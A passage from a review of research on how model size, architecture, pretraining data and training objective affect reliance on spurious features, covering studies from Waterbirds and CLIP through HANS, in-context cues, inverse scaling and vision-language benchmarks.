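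Teney and colleagues quote an earlier study by Wenzel and colleagues, which found no such trade-off and advised against reducing a model's capacity to improve external performance. They object that this advice assumes the positive correlation always holds. But Teney and colleagues' Camelyon17 classifiers all had the same architecture, so that result supports monitoring external accuracy during training, not using a smaller network. Their data on online comments come closer to a test of capacity. The trade-off was minimal when they trained only the last layer of a small language model, and more pronounced when they trained all of it. On Waterbirds, the trade-off appeared whether they trained only the last layer or the whole model.

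### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A test with a known spurious feature can detect reliance that the common line would hide. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, used Waterbirds to compare vision transformers with convolutional networks from the ResNet family. They fine-tuned all the models with ERM. Some had been pretrained on ImageNet-1k, with 1.3 million images, and others on ImageNet-21k, with about ten times as many. The last two columns give accuracy on the worst group:

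| Network | Parameters | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, tiny | 5.6 million | 41.8% | 71.7% |
| Transformer, small | 21.8 million | 46.7% | 85.5% |
| Transformer, base | 86.1 million | 44.6% | 89.3% |
| Convolutional, 50 layers | 23.5 million | 63.5% | 75.1% |
| Convolutional, 101 layers | 42.5 million | 64.9% | 77.5% |
| Convolutional, 50 layers, three times as wide | 211 million | 60.3% | 80.5% |

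The small transformer and the 50-layer convolutional network are almost the same size, so they give the fairest comparison of architectures. The transformer is 10 points better after pretraining on the larger collection and 17 points worse after pretraining on the smaller one. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks perform better with less data because their design already suits images, while a transformer has to learn more from examples.

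The effect of size also depends on the pretraining data. With ImageNet-21k, larger networks did better in both families. With ImageNet-1k, the widest convolutional network scored lowest of the three, and the transformers showed no steady trend. These results agree with the Waterbirds experiments of Pham and colleagues, in which larger networks did better only if they were pretrained, and they also show that the amount or variety of the pretraining data matters.

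Part of the size trend has little to do with shortcuts. After ImageNet-21k pretraining, the tiny transformer seems to have been too small for the task, since it got only 81.6% of the worst group's training images right while all the other networks fitted every training image. The transformers pretrained on the two collections also had different data augmentation, so the 45-point difference for the base model may not come from the images alone.

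Ghosal and colleagues tested reliance on the background directly by placing each of 11,788 birds on both land and water. When the base transformer classified a bird correctly on one background, it made the same prediction on the other 93.9% of the time after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, but only 71.9% of the time after pretraining on ImageNet-1k. The tiny transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k reached 77.6%, higher than the base transformer pretrained on ImageNet-1k.

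*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) found that pretraining had a similar effect when networks were tested on photographs that show a class's spurious feature but not the object itself. The score is the chance that a network assigns the class a higher probability on a genuine example than on one of these photographs. The base transformer scored 0.850 after training on ImageNet-1k and 0.931 after training on ImageNet-21k. Fine-tuning the second version on ImageNet-1k lowered its score to 0.917.

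### Models trained on captions

CLIP models departed most clearly from the common line. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP learns to match images with text, so it can classify a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog", without training on labelled examples. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while CLIP models lose about 6. It cites the original CLIP paper's finding that neither architecture nor model size affected this robustness.

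To find the source of CLIP's robustness, Fang and colleagues changed one factor at a time. They recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs and trained one group of models on the captions and another on the usual class labels. Both groups followed roughly the same line, and neither was nearly as robust as CLIP. Training on captions instead of labels therefore made no difference when the images were the same.

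Fang and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping a varied collection of images but removing most of the text. A CLIP model trained on 15 million captioned photographs from the YFCC collection had an accuracy of 37.9% on ImageNet and an average of 19.9% on the shifted test sets. They trained a second network with the same image architecture, first on the YFCC images without captions and then as an ordinary classifier on the 11% of images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on the shifted sets, so it was about as robust as CLIP for its accuracy.

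The number of images seems to matter less than their source. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) reports that CLIP models trained on 15 million images or fewer follow the same trend as those trained on 400 million. More data did not always help the networks that Taori and colleagues collected. One network trained on a billion Instagram images scored 1.5 points above its predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2, but another, trained on 300 million of Google's images, scored 0.2 points below.

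Some of the apparent benefit of YFCC's varied data may come from using ImageNet as the internal test set, since Shi and colleagues found that the advantage mostly reversed when the test set came from YFCC instead. The caption experiment avoids this problem because both groups of models were trained on the same images.

CLIP is robust to new photographs but can still rely on spurious features. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), a CLIP model recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land. Training data influence which cues a model relies on. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that models trained on one web collection coped better with unusual shapes, while models trained on another coped better with unusual backgrounds and poses.

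Results on the effect of size are mixed. *From What to How* (2025) found that larger CLIP models were consistently better at telling genuine examples of a class from images with only a spurious feature. They were also better at telling the genuine examples from images of unrelated classes, so they may be better classifiers overall. On the similar test in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, a base and a large ConvNeXt, both CLIP-pretrained, scored 0.859 and 0.858, although the large one was about one percentage point more accurate on ImageNet.

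It is also unclear how much of CLIP's remaining trouble comes from backgrounds. CounterAnimals, a benchmark designed to challenge CLIP, contains photographs of animals in common and uncommon settings. According to *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), every CLIP model in the original benchmark lost more than 5 points in the uncommon settings. Two large models lost about 10 and 6 points, and separating the objects from their backgrounds hardly changed these losses. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes much of the difficulty to viewpoint, the size of the animal in the picture and confusion between similar species. If larger models do better on this benchmark, the reason could therefore be that they recognize animals better, rather than that they rely less on the background.

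### Generative classifiers

All the models discussed so far learn to predict a label from an image or to match images with text. A generative classifier instead learns what the inputs of each class look like, and assigns a new input to the class that makes it most probable. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) argue that this prevents a model from relying only on the shortcut. Once the marker gives the right answer for most X-rays, an ordinary classifier has little left to learn, but a generative one must still model the lungs.

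They trained generative and ordinary classifiers on five datasets, without pretraining the classifiers. The shifted score is accuracy on the worst group, except for Camelyon17, where it is accuracy at the new hospital:

| Dataset | Ordinary, internal | Generative, internal | Ordinary, shifted | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
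| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| Online comments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

On Waterbirds and the satellite images, the generative models lay on the same line as the ordinary ones but further along it. They were above the line on CelebA and the comments, and possibly on Camelyon17.

For images, the comparison does not isolate the training objective, because the generative model was also much larger than the classifier and used a pretrained component to compress the images. It had 395 million parameters, while a 50-layer ResNet has 26 million. Li and colleagues also tried ResNets with 101 and 152 layers, but the added depth didn't improve results, except for one of the two increases on the satellite images. Even the deepest ResNet has only about 60 million parameters, far fewer than the generative model. Replacing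 the pretrained component with a simple linear method lowered the generative model's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 79.4% to 61.7%, still far above the ordinary classifier, and raised its accuracy on Camelyon17.

Only the comments provide a comparison at equal size. With the same transformer architecture and parameter count, the ordinary objective gave an average accuracy of 91.4% and a worst-group accuracy of 35.7%, while the generative objective gave 79.8% and 61.4%. Training the ordinary classifier to model the text as well as the label made almost no difference (91.7% and 35.4%), so the gain in worst-group accuracy did not come from learning more about language in general.

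The objective clearly matters, but it may not be the only reason for the 26-point gain. Most of the comments are not toxic, and the generative classifier, as described, compares the two classes without allowing for how common each is. It may therefore label more comments toxic, which would lower average accuracy and could raise accuracy on the worst group. A different ordinary transformer with balanced classes reached 58.1% accuracy on the worst group, only 3 points below the generative model, and 90.1% on average.

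Li and colleagues removed model size as a factor by simulating two linear classifiers, logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis, a generative method that yields the same kind of weighted sum. The spurious feature predicted the correct label 90% of the time, and the core feature had a standard deviation of 0.15 around +1 or −1. Discriminant analysis gave almost no weight to the spurious feature with as few as 16 training examples, whereas logistic regression relied on it until it had thousands of examples.

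The formula for discriminant analysis explains why. If features vary independently within each class, each feature's weight is the difference between its class averages divided by its within-class variance. The core feature's weight is 2/0.0225, or about 89, while a spurious feature of ±1 has a weight of 1.6/0.36, or 4.4. The method therefore gives more weight to whichever feature is more consistent within a class. If the core feature's standard deviation rises to 0.6, its weight falls to 5.6, and the classifier misclassifies about 37% of the minority even with unlimited data. In Li and colleagues' simulation with this noisier core feature, discriminant analysis did worse than logistic regression on both internal and shifted data.

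Size still affected the performance of generative models, but not always in the same direction. Larger models did better on the satellite images and comments, on both internal and shifted data. On Camelyon17, a model 5.5 times as large as another was significantly less accurate at the new hospital. Li and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on limited data.

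## Language and vision-language models of different sizes

A language model can pick up a shortcut from its training data or from the examples in a prompt. Larger models have often handled shortcuts in the training data better than smaller ones, but they have sometimes done worse with shortcuts in the prompt, at least up to a certain size.

### Judging sentences by their shared words

In MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs from the experiments on worst-group error, negation words are not the only spurious feature. Another is how many words the two sentences share. These two pairs show why it is unreliable:

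| First sentence | Second sentence | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| The judge was paid by the actor. | The actor paid the judge. | Yes |
| The actor was paid by the judge. | The actor paid the judge. | No |

In both pairs, the first sentence contains every word of the second. A model that answers "yes" whenever this happens gets the first pair right and the second pair wrong. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found that this rule usually works in MultiNLI's training data, where 2,158 pairs support it and 261 contradict it.

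The HANS test has 30,000 sentence pairs in which the first sentence always contains the words of the second, but the second follows from the first only half the time. BERT, trained for this task on MultiNLI, scored 84% on that dataset's own test. On HANS, it was right on 97% of the pairs where the second sentence follows and 12% of those where it does not. Three older models were right on 6% or less of the latter. When the second sentence swapped subject and object, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", BERT always judged that it followed from the first.

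McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, increasing its size by about 8%, and BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100%. The main exception among the four models was one that ignores word order, which still got only 26% right on pairs like the second one in the table because it could not represent the core feature.

### How larger models used a few counterexamples

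A year later, some larger pretrained models did much better on HANS without any added pairs. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, looked for the reason. They compared two sizes of BERT, with 110 million and 340 million parameters, and two sizes of RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but learned from ten times as much text. They also tested the models on PAWS, a set of question pairs that use the same words but often differ in meaning:

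| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, no pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| BERT base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 39.5% |

The shared-words rule scores 50% on HANS, so the model without pretraining had apparently learned nothing better. Size and pretraining data both helped. Longer training helped about as much as size. An earlier BERT base had scored 53.8%, nearly 9 points less than the one Tu and colleagues trained for longer. Accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, but on HANS it kept rising until about the tenth. Stopping when MultiNLI accuracy levelled off would have missed most of this gain.

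The improvement depended on a small number of counterexamples. Among MultiNLI's 393,000 training pairs, Tu and colleagues counted 727 in which the first sentence contains all the words of the second but the second does not follow. McCoy and colleagues found only 261, probably because the two groups matched words differently. Tu and colleagues then retrained the models without the pairs that shared the most words among those whose second sentence does not follow. With 6.4% of the data removed, most of the pretrained models did no better than chance on HANS. Removing the same number of pairs at random made no difference.

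A large model can memorise 727 exceptions without learning anything general from them, as in the theory of Sagawa and colleagues. The pretrained models evidently did learn something general, probably because they already represented who did what to whom and needed only a few hundred examples to learn to use that information. This fits the results of Pham and colleagues on MultiNLI, where larger models had lower worst-group error only if they were pretrained.

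Larger models did little or no better on PAWS, although its training data also contained 247 counterexamples. A typical pair is "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" To test whether such pairs are harder to learn than the HANS examples, Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples of each type. The models quickly reached 100% on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS. The number of counterexamples a large model needs therefore depends on how hard the core feature is to learn.

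### Planting a shortcut in the prompt

Language models can also learn a task from a few solved examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters, which is called in-context learning. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, studied what happens when these examples contain a shortcut. Their main task was to classify reviews as positive or negative, with four examples in each prompt. They added a meaningless cue, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut.", to the examples with one label. They then added the same cue to test reviews with the other label and measured how far accuracy fell.

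The table averages their results over three sets of reviews. The models belong to two families, GPT-2 and OPT:

| Model | Accuracy without cue | Drop with word cue | Drop with sentence cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 base | 51% | 1 point | 18 points |
| GPT-2 large | 62% | 34 points | 50 points |
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 88% | 10 points | 30 points |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 85% | 6 points | 34 points |
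| OPT, 6.7 billion | 90% | 9 points | 31 points |
| OPT, 13 billion | 93% | 20 points | 33 points |

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts. Results with the word cue support this for GPT-2 and for the largest OPT model, but the three smaller OPT models show no steady trend. With the sentence cue, accuracy drops by nearly the same amount across a tenfold range of OPT sizes, and the largest model remains slightly more accurate than the others. The comparison between GPT-2 models is also less informative than it looks, because the smaller model was barely better than guessing to begin with.

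When the test reviews had no cue, putting the cue in the prompt's examples changed accuracy by less than 5 points in nearly every case. Unexpectedly, in prompts with eight examples, a cue in one example caused a larger drop in accuracy than a cue in four.

A plausible reason why size might help during training but hurt in a prompt is that MultiNLI contains hundreds of counterexamples, which a more capable model uses better, whereas the prompts in this experiment contain none. If both positive examples end in "movie" and neither negative example does, the cue fits the labels as well as the meaning of the reviews does. A model that learns more from its prompt will then also learn more about the cue, while a model that learns almost nothing from its prompt will learn little about either the cue or the meaning.

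*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) develops a related theory in which smaller models emphasise the most important hidden features of a prompt, while larger ones cover more features and are therefore easier to distract. But the size effect is not universal. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) made the examples of one class long and those of the other short, and tested OPT models from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. How strongly a model picked up the length cue depended on both the dataset and the model.

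### Inverse scaling and its reversal

Inverse scaling means that performance gets worse as models grow. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find examples, in which two of the eleven winning tasks involved spurious patterns in the prompt.

In one of them, Hindsight Neglect, the model has to say whether a person was right to take a bet. The prompt gives ten solved examples, and in all of them people win the good bets and lose the bad ones. The final question breaks this pattern. For instance, David takes a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and wins. The expected value is

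0.94 × (−$50) + 0.06 × $5 = −$46.70

so it was a bad decision, but a model that goes by the outcome will approve of it. The smaller models in the contest answered more or less at random. Many of the larger ones did worse than that, because they had picked up the pattern.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, gave the contest tasks to PaLM, a family that included a larger model than any in the contest:

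| Task and prompt | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% |
| With an extra solved example | 54.0% | 14.0% | 61.3% | 86.7% |
| With the same example and its reasoning | 54.9% | 56.5% | 90.8% | 97.1% |
| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0% | 39.9% | 44.6% | 90.6% |

Wei and colleagues suggest that such tasks contain an easier "distractor task", which in this case is judging a bet by its outcome. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized models can do only the distractor task, and the largest models can do the real one. If this is right, the trend Tang and colleagues saw could also reverse in larger models, since the largest model they tested had only 13 billion parameters.

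However, the smallest PaLM model was trained on 40 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and the other three on 780 billion, so the drop from 46.7% to 20.0% that creates the U-shape may not come from size alone. Among the three models trained on the same amount of data, accuracy rises with each increase in size.

The other spurious-pattern task, Repetitive Algebra, presents nine solved equations whose answer is 39, then one whose answer is 35. The model must then solve another equation whose answer is 39, so copying the most recent answer gives the wrong result. Larger models did worse in some families, including GPT-3, but PaLM improved steadily with size.

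By 2025, these tasks were too easy to be very informative. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested three models that reason at length before answering (Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3). Most had nearly perfect accuracy on both tasks.

But longer reasoning caused a similar problem on a new task. When Gema and colleagues asked models to predict students' grades from facts about their lives, without solved examples, some models started with sensible estimates but made worse ones as they reasoned longer. They gave more weight to sleep and stress and less to hours of study, even though study hours mattered more in the data. Solved examples largely corrected this by showing the models which feature to use, whereas in Hindsight Neglect the examples had created the shortcut.

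### Everyday shortcuts in images

Vision-language models such as GPT-4o differ from CLIP in that they answer questions about images in words. Their training data are too large and varied for researchers to list every spurious correlation in advance. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, therefore worked backwards from mistakes:

1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images, and it got 11,225 wrong.
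2. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to a spurious feature, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases.
3. For each case, an image generator produced ten pictures with the feature and ten without it. The correct answer was the same in all of them. For example, if an umbrella had led the model to say that it was raining, both sets showed sunny weather, but only one included umbrellas.
4. They kept a case if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

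This left 124 spurious correlations, each with one original image and ten generated ones. All 15 models that Yang and colleagues tested scored 37.9% or lower on the original images, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, they scored between 64% and 85%.

The researchers chose only original images that GPT-4o had already got wrong, and other models probably make many of the same mistakes, which partly explains the scores below chance. GPT-4o scored only 15.3% on the originals but 47.0% on the generated images, the third-highest score on that set. The generated images are therefore fairer for comparing models, though they are also simpler. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not show how well current models would do.

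Two families in the test included models of different sizes with known parameter counts:

| Model | Original images | Generated images | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion | 31.5% | 38.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 33.9% | 42.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |

The larger Llama did worse than the smaller one on the spurious correlations and better on ordinary questions. The larger Qwen did slightly better than the smaller one on the original images and slightly worse on ordinary questions. With 124 original images, each score on them has a margin of error of about 8 points, so neither difference is convincing.

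Training had a much clearer effect. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the two smaller models on some of the correlations and tested them on others:

| Fine-tuning data | Llama, unseen correlations | Qwen, unseen correlations | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 35.2% | 73.4% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 34.4% | 71.2% | 79.8% |
| Original images | 59.2% | 45.6% | 66.5% | 81.4% |
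| Generated images | 80.0% | 78.4% | 56.8% | 67.2% |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.8% | 64.7% | 74.5% |

Training on generated images roughly doubled accuracy on correlations the models had not seen, but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 to 17 points. Yang and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the models' normal performance depends partly on shortcuts. The models may instead have learned a new shortcut. In the fine-tuning data, the answer suggested by the most prominent feature is usually wrong, so a model could do well by avoiding that answer, which is often right on ordinary questions. Mixing in ordinary questions recovered about half of the loss, which is consistent with both explanations.

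Yang and colleagues also improved the smaller Qwen's accuracy without any training, by adding a warning to the prompt that told it to describe possible spurious features before answering. Its accuracy on the original images rose from 37.9% to 51.6%, and its accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall.

### Sizes within one model family

In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested 19 vision-language models from four families on 29,386 questions, divided into narrow subtasks such as organic chemistry or fitting pieces of a picture together. In each subtask with at least 20 questions, they compared every pair of models from the same family. The larger model was ahead in 74.8% of the 10,434 comparisons, and the smaller one led by at least five questions in 375 (3.6%). When they compared only the smallest and largest models in each family, the smallest led by that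 margin in 9 of 666 comparisons.

Some of the reversals were large. On the picture puzzles, a Qwen3-VL model with 4 billion parameters scored 84%, while one with 30 billion scored 60%. The larger model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, so it is unclear which has more capacity. But a 32-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters also scored 22 points below the 4-billion-parameter model.

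With more than 10,000 comparisons, some reversals will occur by chance, and Saxena and colleagues treat their significance tests as exploratory. Models in the same family can differ in their training data and image-processing component as well as in size. Because the researchers did not plant any cues, the study cannot show whether the larger models failed by using shortcuts. About a quarter of the reversals remained when the researchers asked the models to reason step by step.

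Experiments with a known cue give more direct evidence. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examines Tülu 3, a family of language models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions on the same examples. These examples contained accidental patterns. Answers in Malay and Indonesian tended to be short, and requests containing "Write a Python function" tended to get code with no introduction. The paper compares each model's responses to the same request with and without the triggering feature. All three models had learned the patterns, the smallest most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size.

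The training method can also change which model size does best. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compared Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. On one instruction-following task with spurious features in 90% of the training data, the three scored 34%, 33% and 31% after learning from example answers. With DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, they scored 36%, 37% and 38%. With KTO, which trains on answers labelled individually as good or bad, they scored 45%, 33% and 42%.

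Larger models may also benefit more from a correction for shortcut learning. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) finds that reward models, which score another model's answers, can judge an answer about an image from its text alone. Versions with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters all did poorly on some unfamiliar data, although the largest was the most accurate overall. Reweighting training examples to discourage this shortcut raised accuracy on unfamiliar data by 6.4, 6.8 and 10.4 points respectively. Sagawa and colleagues found the opposite pattern, but in large models that had fitted every training example. The reward models were also pretrained, which may have given the largest one better features to use instead of the shortcut.
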